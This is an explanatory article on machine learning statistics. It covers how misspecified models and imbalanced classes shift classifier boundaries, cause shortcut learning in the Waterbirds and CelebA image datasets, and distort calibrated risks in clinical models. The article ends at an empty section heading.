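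KL(P₀, P) = average of log(p₀(x)/p(x)), with x drawn from P₀,

where p₀(x) and p(x) are the probabilities or densities that the two distributions give to x. This is the extra log loss from predicting with P instead of the truth, so the best wrong answer is the candidate with the lowest expected log loss. The theorem requires that the prior put enough weight near that candidate and that the set of candidates not be too complex.

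The weights concentrate on the candidate with the lowest expected log loss, even if it predicts poorly, because differences in log loss add up. If one candidate's expected log loss is 0.01 lower per observation than another's, then after 1,000 observations the ratio of its weight to the other's has typically grown by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000.

The clinic model that ignores travel is an example if the only travellers are the 1% of patients who have malaria. Its best candidate gives every patient a 1% chance of malaria. After 10,000 records, the posterior for that chance is centred on about 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. After a million records, the standard deviation is 0.01 points. The prediction for the next traveller has barely changed, but the model now assigns near certainty to a chance of about 1%, when the true chance for travellers is 100%.

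Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews two complications. When the model is wrong, the posterior's width generally does not match how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, so its intervals can be unreliable even for the best wrong answer. The posterior may also settle away from the best single candidate if the set of candidates is not convex, meaning that some mixtures of candidates are not themselves candidates. In simulations of such a case, it approached the best mixture instead.

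A Bayesian who assumes that vaccinated and unvaccinated people respond at equal rates will become more certain that 58% of adults are vaccinated as more responses come in. If the Bayesian instead assumes that vaccinated people are between one and two times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people, the estimate is a range of 41% to 58%. More responses cannot narrow that range, because they contain no information about the people who did not respond.

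### Where a classifier differs from a survey

A survey average is a single number, but a flexible classifier can make a separate prediction for each kind of person. Suppose a classifier is trained on the later responses in the two-group model, with each person's group as an input. It will correctly predict an 80% chance of vaccination for group A and 40% for group B. The only effect of overrepresenting group A is that the estimate for group B rests on fewer examples, and more data collected in the same way improves both estimates.

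If the classifier cannot use group membership, it predicts 72% for everyone. More data doesn't correct this, as with the clinic model that ignores travel. A classifier that knows the group can still fail if some kinds of people never appear in its data, since it must extrapolate from the others.

It also fails if, among people with identical features, whether they respond depends on the answer itself. When vaccinated people are 38% more likely to respond, the odds of vaccination in the data are 1.38 times the true odds for every kind of person. A flexible classifier learns those inflated odds, so it predicts 58% where the true chance is 50%. Its yes-or-no answer changes only for people whose true chance lies between 42% and 50%, so its error rate may hardly rise even though its probabilities are too high almost everywhere. The classifier would still look perfectly calibrated on held-out responses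 from the same survey, because 58% of the respondents it gives a 58% chance really are vaccinated.

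## How majority data moves the boundary between two unequal classes

Extra majority examples can raise a classifier's error on the minority class even when every example is correctly labeled and drawn fairly from its class, and the model uses the right feature. The effect is clearest in the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues used this effect to explain why subsampling works so well in practice in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022). An earlier paper, *Handling Inter-class and Intra-class Imbalance in Class-imbalanced Learning* (2021), showed the same effect in an example with 3 minority and 15 majority points.

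### A boundary that depends on two points

Suppose each input is a single number. The majority class has its mean at −4 and the minority class at +4, and both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at 0 gives both classes the same error. The maximum-margin boundary lies midway between the rightmost majority point and the leftmost minority point.

The most extreme point in a sample tends to lie further out as the sample grows. The highest of 100 Gaussian draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. The leftmost of 100 minority points therefore lies at about 4 − 2.51 = 1.49. The table shows what happens as only the majority grows.

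| Majority points | Rightmost majority point | Boundary | Minority error | Average error on the training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.49 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | −0.76 | 0.37 | 0.00014 | 0.00002 |
| 10,000 | −0.15 | 0.67 | 0.00043 | 0.000006 |

These errors are approximate because they are calculated with each extreme point at its average position. In real samples the positions vary, which makes the average minority error somewhat higher in every row. But as long as a gap remains between the classes, a new majority point can only leave the boundary where it is or push it towards the minority.

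The minority error rises about fourteenfold while the average error falls by a factor of five. Most of this shift in the boundary is desirable if the only goal is a low average error. When the majority is 100 times as common, the boundary with the lowest average error is at ln(100)/8, or 0.58, and the maximum-margin boundary at 0.67 is only slightly past it. The extra data does harm if an error on the minority class matters more than an error on the majority class, as it does when the minority class is a disease.

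### Distributions with and without tails

Chaudhuri and colleagues generalised this example. Let U(n) be the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n, which is roughly the largest value in n draws. With m minority points and p majority points, the boundary lies about (U(p) − U(m))/2 from the centre.

Gaussian and exponential distributions have tails that thin out but never end, so U(n) keeps growing as n increases. For such distributions, Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that subsampling very probably gives a boundary much closer to the centre if U(p) − U(m) is large compared with the random variation in the extremes. Subsampling also gives a lower worst-class error, the error on the class where the model does worse. The theorem assumes that the class means move apart as the majority grows, because otherwise the classes would eventually overlap and no boundary could separate the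 training data.

Their explicit error bounds for Gaussians are too loose to show the size of the effect. They guarantee a difference only when the majority is more than 200 trillion times as large as the minority, so the worked example is a better guide. The version for many features also needs extreme imbalance, because for Gaussian data the majority count must exceed roughly the sixteenth power of the minority count.

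When the distributions are bounded, extra majority data can move the boundary only a limited distance. Suppose the majority is spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the minority between 0 and 1. The leftmost of 100 minority points lies at about 0.01. No majority point can lie above 0, so however many there are, the boundary moves no further than about 0.005, halfway to that minority point. With 100 points from each class, the boundary misses 0 by about the same amount on average, but is equally likely to fall on either side. The worst-class error therefore averages about 0.005 with or without subsampling. Adding majority data still doubles the minority's average error, from about 0.0025 to 0.005, after which it stops rising. For bounded distributions in general, Chaudhuri and colleagues proved only that, with some fixed probability, using all the data does at least as well as subsampling.

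Their experiments tested unequal groups instead of unequal classes. They used an image network trained on Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They reduced the network's features to four numbers per image and fitted a linear classifier to them. Balancing the groups by subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89%. On CelebA, it rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Histograms of the features showed long tails, which fits the theory. But the experiments didn't include bounded features for comparison, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the tails. In the theory for groups, the imbalance turns the boundary towards the spurious feature instead of sliding it sideways.

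### Why ordinary learning bounds miss the shift

Standard learning theory bounds the worst error among all classifiers that fit the training data. Subsampling discards examples, so more classifiers fit the remaining data and the bound can only get worse. By this reasoning, subsampling should never help.

In the Gaussian example with 100 points per class, any boundary between −1.49 and 1.49 fits the data. With 10,000 majority points, the range is −0.15 to 1.49. The worst boundary for the minority is 1.49 in both cases, with an error of about 0.006, so a bound based on the worst boundary doesn't reflect any harm from the added data. But training picks the middle of the range, which moves towards the minority because the extra majority points rule out only boundaries on the majority's side.

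### When both classes grow together

Collecting more of the same mixture adds minority points too, and that helps, but slowly. At a ratio of ten to one, 100 minority points and 1,000 majority points put the boundary at 0.37. With 1,000 and 10,000 points it is at 0.31, and the minority error falls from 0.00014 to 0.00011. For Gaussian classes the shift is roughly

ln(p/m) / (2√(2 ln m)).

If the ratio of majority to minority examples is fixed, only the denominator grows as data is added, and halving the shift requires raising the minority count to the fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion. If the tails are exponential, the shift does not shrink. At a ratio of ten to one, it stays at ln(10)/2 (about 1.15) times the scale of the distribution as long as the classes remain separable.

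With fixed means at −4 and +4, the Gaussian classes soon stop being separable as the sample grows. With 10,000 minority and 100,000 majority points, the two samples usually overlap, so no maximum-margin boundary exists. Logistic regression still works, and with more data its boundary approaches the one with the lowest average error, at ln(10)/8, or 0.29. Even with unlimited data in this ratio, the minority error is 0.00010, about three times its value at the balanced boundary.

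### What the number of minority examples limits

The shift comes from the fitting rule as much as from the data. A different rule could use every example by placing the boundary midway between the two class averages. The boundary's average squared distance from 0 would then be (1/m + 1/p)/4. With 100 points per class, this rule typically misses by 0.07, compared with about 0.3 for the maximum-margin rule. Increasing the majority class to 10,000 points reduces the typical miss to 0.05. More majority data can't reduce it below 0.05, because the minority average is still computed from 100 points.

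Logistic regression has a similar limit when the classes overlap and the model has the correct form. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that the error in the estimated weights then shrinks at the rate 1/√m, where m is the number of rare cases, even if the full dataset is vastly larger. Dropping common cases loses almost no precision if all the rare cases are kept and the remaining common ones still far outnumber them. Copying the rare cases adds no information and can make the estimates less precise. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to nonlinear models.

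Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked whether any method could avoid this dependence on the number of minority examples. They considered inputs between 0 and 1 and let the density of each class have any shape, as long as its values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Half of the test inputs come from each class, and excess error now means error above that of the best possible classifier.

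They proved that for every method there is a pair of class distributions on which its expected excess error is at least

1 / (600 × m^(1/3)).

This bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. Unlimited majority data would reveal the majority's density exactly, but the method would still have to decide whether the minority's density is higher or lower at each input. Only minority examples provide that information, however much the classes overlap.

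A simple subsampling method achieves the same rate. It keeps m examples of each class, divides the range into about m^(1/3) bins and predicts the more common label in each bin. Its excess error is at most a constant divided by m^(1/3), so halving this bound takes eight times as many minority examples. The rate is minimax, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate. A method that uses more information about the classes can do better on specific problems. For example, if the classes are Gaussian with equal spread, the error of the rule based on class averages shrinks faster as m grows.

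Majority data can help more when the imbalance is between groups that share the same relation between inputs and labels. An older patient's record can then be informative about a younger patient with the same test results. Chatterji and colleagues measured the overlap τ between the groups' inputs on a scale from 0 (no inputs in common) to 1 (identical distributions). The lower bound on excess error then depends on

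(2 − τ)m + τp

instead of m alone. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, this count is 200 when τ is 0, 210 when τ is 0.001 and 5,150 when τ is 0.5. The bound therefore leaves room for majority data to help once τ is well above m/p, here 0.01. Below that, the minority count sets the rate.

They also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images. They held out a fifth of these for validation. The training loss weighted dogs more heavily, and the test set had equal numbers of each animal. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both, at five cats to one dog, raised accuracy by less than 2 points more than adding only dogs.

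### When moving the threshold is enough

If extra majority data only shifts the boundary sideways, an engineer could keep all the data and shift the boundary back. In the one-dimensional example, this corrects the shift completely. With 10,000 majority points, the nearest majority point is at −0.15 and the nearest minority point is at 1.49. The engineer needs to put the boundary at 0, which is about ten times as far from the minority point as from the majority point.

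With many features, a boundary has a direction as well as a position. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) proves that requiring a maximum-margin boundary to keep unequal distances from the two classes moves it without changing its direction. Changing the threshold is therefore enough only if the direction is already good.

In a theorem about two classes with means at μ and −μ and independent noise of variance 1 in each of d features, the effect of shifting the boundary depends on how the number of minority examples, m, compares with d/‖μ‖² and d/‖μ‖⁴. Suppose there are 10,000 features and ‖μ‖² is 10, which makes these values 1,000 and 100. If m is well above 1,000, the original boundary has a low error on both classes. If m is well inside the range from 100 to 1,000, the original boundary misses nearly all of the minority, but a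 suitable shift makes both errors low. If m is well below 100, no shift does better than guessing, because noise in the few minority examples has corrupted the boundary's direction. More majority data does not change which case applies. These cut-offs are only orders of magnitude, since the theorem describes a limit in which the number of features grows.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) also proves that the boundary's direction can be wrong. With severe imbalance and a very large number of features, the minority examples have almost no effect on the maximum-margin classifier, and its test error is at least 1/8.

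Moving the threshold is more dependable when the classes overlap. In *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, Glasserman and Li (2021) extended a result by Owen, studying logistic regression with a fixed set of minority examples and unlimited majority data. The intercept, which sets the boundary's position, goes to minus infinity, so the model eventually predicts the majority for almost every input. The other weights settle at finite values, so a new threshold can undo the effect of the growing imbalance.

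Changing the threshold cannot correct the other weights, which in the limit of extreme imbalance depend on the minority examples only through their average. If the majority is Gaussian, the model learns weights that would be right if the minority had the same variances and correlations. If the minority's variances or correlations differ, the direction of the boundary can be wrong at every threshold. Glasserman and Li cite earlier work showing that a penalty on large weights shrinks these weights to zero as the imbalance grows.

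In practice, engineers have to choose the threshold from data. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested this on 45 classification tasks, 30 of them artificial, with four kinds of model. Musayev chose each threshold on held-out examples to maximise F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the rare cases and raises few false alarms. Tuning raised F1 by 0.06 on average. The gain was 0.12 when the majority was 15 to 40 times as large as the minority, but only 0.04 when it was more than 100 times as large. Musayev suggests that the held-out data then contains too few rare cases to place the threshold reliably.

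## How majority data rewards shortcuts in image classifiers

Extra majority data can shift the boundary between two classes. If most of the added examples contain a shortcut, it can also change which features a classifier relies on. Much of the evidence comes from the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets.

### Two datasets with a shortcut

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. The spurious feature is the background, which shows either forest or open water. The 4,795 training images form four groups.

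| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right and every image in the two small groups wrong.

The shortcut is weaker in CelebA, where blond men are the smallest group. Only 24% of the women are blond, so gender alone never makes "blond" the more likely label. But because just 2% of the men are blond, a classifier that uses gender needs stronger evidence from the hair before it labels a man blond.

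Sagawa and colleagues trained standard neural networks on both datasets until the networks fit almost every training image, including at least 99.9% of the rare images in the worst group. On new images, the average error was 2.7% for Waterbirds and 5.2% for CelebA, but the worst-group error was 40% for Waterbirds and 59% for CelebA.

### Larger models did worse on rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether model size matters. They reweighted the training examples so that all four groups counted equally. For CelebA, they varied the width of an image network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on random combinations of image features from an existing network, and varied the number of combinations from 1 to 10,000.

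On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model that fit every training image did better than 42.4%. Larger models had lower average error on both datasets.

The small models couldn't fit all the training data. They misclassified 12.4% of the training images in their worst group on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. Reweighting gave such mistakes more weight in the training loss, so relying on the shortcut would have raised the loss. Without reweighting, small models had no advantage over large ones. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size.

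### What it costs to memorise an example

To explain these results, Sagawa and colleagues analysed logistic regression on artificial data with three kinds of features. Core features reflect the label, like the bird itself. Spurious features reflect the other attribute, like the background. Noise features are random and differ for every training example, and they are useless for new inputs. A model memorises a training example when it uses the noise features to fit that example.

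With enough noise features, a straight boundary can separate the training examples, and gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Among all weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side, this classifier's weights have the smallest sum of squares. Memorising an example means raising its score through its noise features. If the squares of those features add up to S, raising the score by r adds r²/S to the sum of squared weights. The noise features of different examples barely overlap, so these increases add up across examples, and memorising one example hardly affects the predictions for any other.

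Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1 according to the label, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, so its sign is wrong for 16% of examples. The spurious feature is exactly +1 or −1, matching the label in the majority groups and contradicting it in the minority groups. A model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise just the minority examples, while one that uses only the core feature has to memorise at least 16% of all examples.

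With 300 minority and 300 majority examples, a model that uses the shortcut must memorise 300 examples, while one that uses the core feature must memorise about 95. With 2,700 majority examples, the shortcut still requires memorising 300, but the core feature requires about 480. Adding majority data therefore makes the shortcut require less memorisation than the core feature.

The maximum-margin classifier uses a mixture of the two features. The table shows its approximate errors on new inputs when the number of noise features is very large and the minority is fixed at 300 examples.

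| Majority examples | Minority error | Majority error | Average error on the training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 900 | 33% | 6% | 13% |
| 2,700 | 58% | 1% | 7% |
| 29,700 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 1% |

Most of this rise in minority error would occur with any method that minimises average error, because the spurious feature does predict the label in these mixtures. In the last three rows, the classifier with the lowest possible average error gets 33%, 54% and 90% of the minority wrong. But a small model with no noise features, and with the groups reweighted to count equally, has a minority error near 16% in every row.

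Sagawa and colleagues proved that large models fail in this way under extreme conditions. Their theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, a core feature with a noise variance of at least 1, and an almost noiseless spurious feature. It also limits S, so that memorising examples requires large weights. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier then very probably has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. They also proved that a reweighted model with no noise features has a worst-group error below one quarter at the 2,000-to-1 ratio, given unlimited data and a noiseless spurious feature. In Waterbirds, images with a matching background outnumber the others by only 19 to 1, so the theorem supports the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect there.

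They also ran simulations with 3,000 training examples each. When the majority made up 90% of the data, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the majority made up 50%, large models did better on the worst group than any small one. Large models also did best when the researchers replaced the spurious features with pure noise, so the shortcut caused the harm. But because the total was fixed, raising the majority's share from 50% to 90% also cut the minority from 1,500 examples to 300, so the simulations can't separate the effect of more majority data from that of less minority data.

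### Why reweighting fails in large models

If a model can fit every example, reweighting has no lasting effect on its boundary. An example's influence on the weights shrinks as e^(−gm), where m is its distance from the boundary and g is the size of the weights. Counting an example 100 times is therefore equivalent to moving it closer to the boundary by ln(100)/g, which is 0.9 when g is 5 but only 0.05 when g is 100. As the weights keep growing, the reweighted model approaches the same maximum-margin boundary as the unweighted one.

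Reweighting can still work if something keeps the network's weights small. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues combined a much stronger penalty on large weights with group DRO, a method that continually shifts training weight towards the groups with the highest loss. Worst-group error fell to 15% on Waterbirds and 13% on CelebA. On CelebA, neither change was enough alone. Group DRO with the usual weak penalty left worst-group error at 59%. Ordinary training with the strong penalty left it at 62%, because the network no longer fit most of the rare training images.

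### Discarding majority images

Subsampling tests the effect of the amount of majority data more directly, because it keeps the whole smallest group and removes images only from the others. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to 1,387 images, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on those images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with over 60% for large networks trained on the full set with reweighting.

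With subsampling, however, average error was 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best large network trained on every image without reweighting. Subsampling also made blond and non-blond people equally common, so part of the gain may have come from moving the boundary between those classes instead of weakening the link between hair color and gender.

Whether a smaller training set helps depends on which images it keeps. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) compared three training sets drawn from Waterbirds. Worst-group error was 19% with all the images, 38% with a random tenth, and 8% with a tenth chosen to contain many images that lack the shortcut, although average error rose from 2% to 7% with the chosen tenth.

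They chose those images without group labels, by training one model to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible and then favouring the images on which that model had a high loss. Going from the random tenth to the full set added more of the same mixture and halved the worst-group error. It also reduced worst-group error on the three other image datasets they tested.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is a mention of certain identities, such as a religion.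 The table shows worst-group error in per cent.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, unweighted | 14.5 | 20.3 | 32.4 | 38.7 |
| Classes subsampled | 17.6 | 20.1 | 35.1 | 48.8 |
| Classes reweighted | 13.9 | 17.1 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| Groups subsampled | 10.9 | 14.4 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| Groups reweighted | 12.4 | 15.7 | 30.4 | 28.0 |
| Group DRO | 12.9 | 13.1 | 22.0 | 30.1 |

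Subsampling the groups gave a lower worst-group error than unweighted training on all four datasets, despite using only 3% to 19% of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the advice to "just collect more data" when the goal is to lower worst-group error.

The gain was smallest on MultiNLI, where negation words appear in only 7% of the examples. Balancing the groups there discards a lot of useful text to remove a shortcut that rarely applies. Subsampling the classes raised the error on three datasets, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it can discard much of the worst group, which is already small.

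Reweighting the groups worked about as well as subsampling them. This seems to conflict with the theory, but these networks stopped training early. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that the best reweighted CelebA network had trained on only 44% of the majority images when it stopped, so it had in effect subsampled them. When they didn't allow early stopping or strong penalties, worst-group error rose by an average of 12 percentage points with reweighting and 1.5 points with subsampling.

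Unweighted training also did far better here than in 2019, with a worst-group error of 20% on CelebA instead of 59%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the lowest worst-group error on held-out images, which requires group labels for those images. When they chose by average error instead, the worst-group error of unweighted training was 16 points higher on average.

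### Keeping all the data

Subsampling by group requires a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement and keeps all the data. It first trains a model briefly and lists the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated many times. The method depends on the first model learning mainly the shortcut, so that its mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails.

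On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes included 88% of the waterbirds on land. These made up 19% of the list, compared with about 1% of the training set. Worst-group error fell from 27% to 13% on Waterbirds and from 53% to 19% on CelebA, but average error on CelebA rose from 4% to 12%.

The list also contained many images of waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the minority class, even though the shortcut works on these images. Leaving them out raised worst-group error by 6 points. Replacing each example on the list with a random one from the same group raised that error by only 0.7 points, so the method helps mainly by changing the balance of groups.

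The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues tuned the unweighted baseline more successfully and found that *Just Train Twice* made no difference on Waterbirds, did 4 points worse on CelebA, and did 6.5 points better on CivilComments. Simply reweighting the classes achieved almost the same result on CivilComments.

The method still needs group labels for the held-out images used to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group error on CelebA was 59%. For Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, but that held-out set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Real held-out data usually has the same imbalance as the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several other remedies with imbalanced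 held-out data and found that it had too few minority examples to choose settings reliably.

### Why training learns the shortcut first

*Just Train Twice* relies on models learning the shortcut early, and two papers from 2026 explain when they do. Fazla and Hashemi studied an idealised, very wide network in which the spurious and core features each have a strength. They proved that early training favours the spurious feature if

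(2α − 1) × strength of the spurious feature > strength of the core feature,

where α is the majority's share of the training data. During that period the expected loss is below ln 2, or 0.69, on majority examples and above it on minority ones. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, the condition holds once the majority's share exceeds 75%. If the spurious feature is the weaker of the two, no amount of majority data can satisfy it.

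*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a task in which the core features are perfectly reliable but harder to use than the shortcut. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values, the core features, differ, and neither is informative alone. The third value, the shortcut, equals the label except in a small share λ of examples, and the remaining values are random. The network sees each example only once, so memorisation does not affect the result.

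From the start, the third value pushes the weights in a consistent direction. The initial push towards the true rule is about √d times smaller, so the network learns the shortcut first. Once the network classifies majority examples confidently, their log loss is almost flat, and they provide very little further push towards the true rule. Minority examples still have a high loss, but there are too few of them to make up for this.

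LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, majority error approaches 0% and minority error approaches 100%. This happens even when the network has as many examples as it would need to learn the rule if there were no shortcut.

The outcome changes if λ stays constant. In simulations with a large enough λ, some neurons eventually learned the true rule, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the true rule grows at a rate of

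2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This rate falls from 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the data to 0.09 when it makes up 1%. At 1%, the true rule therefore needs four to five times as many examples in total to overtake the shortcut, but only about half as many minority examples. Each minority example has more influence because the network gets it wrong more confidently. In this calculation, adding majority data to a fixed minority doesn't stop the network from learning the true rule, whereas in the memorisation argument it does. The difference matters in practice because most image classifiers pass through their training data many times and can memorise it.

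### How far this holds for pretrained models

Engineers now usually take a network pretrained on a large collection of images or text, from which it has learned general features, and fine-tune it on their own data. Making these pretrained models larger generally does no harm. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that their worst-group error fell or stayed about the same as size increased, while size made little difference for models with random starting weights. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) also found that larger pretrained models usually did better on the worst group, but only when the classes were balanced with a suitable method.

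The composition of the fine-tuning data still matters. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks until they fit almost every training example. On CelebA and CivilComments, giving the minority class more weight improved worst-group accuracy at first, but with further training it fell to about the level of unbalanced training, or lower. They attribute the drop to overfitting on the rare group within the minority class.

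Subsampling the classes lowered worst-group error on one image dataset, CelebA, and raised it on the other, Waterbirds. On CelebA, it removed more than four fifths of the non-blond people but kept every blond man. On Waterbirds, it removed about 70% of the landbirds, including all but about 56 of the 184 shown on water.

The CelebA result shows that a surplus of majority images can still harm a rare group after pretraining, but the harm depends on the training procedure. Idrissi and colleagues also used pretrained networks, and they tuned the settings and stopping time for the worst group. With this tuning, subsampling the classes on CelebA barely changed that group's error, from 20.3% to 20.1%, but subsampling all four groups reduced it to 14.4%.

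## What balancing the data does to predicted disease risks

Researchers judged the bird and hair-colour classifiers by their answers, which often improved when majority images were discarded. A doctor deciding whether to refer a patient usually also needs a probability. Balancing the training data tends to make predicted risks much too high, while barely changing which patients rank as riskiest.

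### Calibrated overall, overconfident on the minority

Suppose a model tells each of 1,000 patients that they don't have a certain disease, always with 90% confidence. The table uses invented counts.

| | Patients | Confidence | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 900 | 90% | 846 | 94% |
| Minority group | 100 | 90% | 54 | 54% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

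The model is calibrated overall, but it is overconfident by 36 percentage points in the minority group. The majority group is nine times as large, so underconfidence of 4 points there cancels the error. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) warn in *Calibrate* that calibration plots can hide errors in the same way, because they average over predictions of similar confidence.

A doctor who knows which group a patient belongs to could correct this error. The doctor can't make the same correction when patients are sorted by their true diagnosis, because the diagnosis isn't known yet. If every patient has a 10% risk, a model that predicts 10% for everyone gives the correct risk. Its answer is still "healthy" with 90% confidence, which is wrong for every patient who turns out to be ill. High confidence in wrong answers for the minority class therefore doesn't prove that the probabilities are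 bad. Classwise calibration avoids this problem by sorting patients by their predicted risk instead of their diagnosis.

### Why close fitting distorts the minority's scores more

Some overconfidence comes from fitting the training data too closely. Lyu and colleagues calculated how a classifier's scores differ between training examples and new ones. They simulated 10,000 examples, 15% of them from the minority class, with 4,000 features each, and trained a maximum-margin classifier on them. On new examples, each class's scores followed a bell curve, and the two curves overlapped. The training scores followed the same curves, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin was exactly at the margin instead.

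The classifier lifts those scores by exploiting the noise in individual training examples, as the large image networks did when they memorised rare photographs. The amount of lifting has a limit. With n examples and d features, and scores scaled so that each bell curve has variance 1, the average squared lift is at most

(1 − ρ²) × d/n,

where ρ is 1 if the boundary has exactly the right direction and 0 if its direction is useless. More features per example leave more room for distortion.

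Both classes share this limit. Lyu and colleagues' equations imply that at the largest possible margin, the total lift is the same in each class. When the minority makes up 15% of the data, its average example therefore gets 85/15, or 5.7, times as much lift as the average majority example. According to the equations, about 61% of the minority's training scores in this simulation lie on the margin, compared with 18% of the majority's. The classifier makes no training errors, but it misclassifies about 25% of new minority examples and 3% of new majority examples.

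Lyu and colleagues found the same pile-up at the margin in three real datasets: gene activity in 953 blood cells, 555 photographs of dogs and deer, and 6,377 film reviews. The minority class made up 20%, 10% and 2% of the examples, respectively, and test accuracy was lower for that class.

In smaller simulations, the researchers moved the decision boundary until both classes had the same error, then converted the scores into probabilities. Calibration still got worse as the minority class's share of the data fell. The theory only partly explains this trend, and the size of the effect depends on how the scores are converted. The researchers fixed the overall size of the weights at 1 instead of letting it grow during training. In their analysis, a larger sample with the same class shares and number of features reduces both the errors and the miscalibration.

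### Balanced training data in a cancer model

Many clinical risk models use few features and are trained on thousands of patients, so they cannot fit every training example. Researchers often balance the data for these models anyway. They may subsample the majority class (medical papers usually call this undersampling), copy random patients from the minority class, or create artificial ones with SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique).

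Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three on records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on four fifths of the records, with the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it as predictors.

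Balancing did not improve how well the model ranked patients by risk. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen ill patient than for a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 both with and without balancing.

However, balancing the data made the predicted risks far too high. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the logarithm of every patient's predicted odds to make the predictions right on average. It was about 0.06 for the models trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing. At −1.50, the predicted odds are 4.5 times what they should be, so a patient whose true risk is 20% gets a prediction of 53%.

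Balancing helped the models find more cancers at the standard threshold of 50%. Without balancing, they flagged about 30% of malignant tumours (sensitivity) and left 96% of benign tumours unflagged (specificity). After balancing, both figures were roughly 70% to 80%. But lowering the threshold on the original model to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in its training data, had about the same effect without changing its predicted probabilities.

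Inflated risks matter when a doctor chooses the referral threshold on medical grounds. Referring everyone above a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary referrals for each cancer found. Net benefit accounts for this trade-off by subtracting the false positives from the true positives, with each false positive weighted by the odds at the threshold (1/9 for a 10% threshold). At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better than using them.

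Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,500 or 5,000 patients and 3 to 24 features. When 1% of patients had the disease, the median calibration intercept after balancing was −4.5 or lower. Balancing never raised the median AUC. Subsampling discarded most of the data, leaving about 25 ill and 25 healthy people for training when 1% of 2,500 patients had the disease.

### More flexible models and real hospital data

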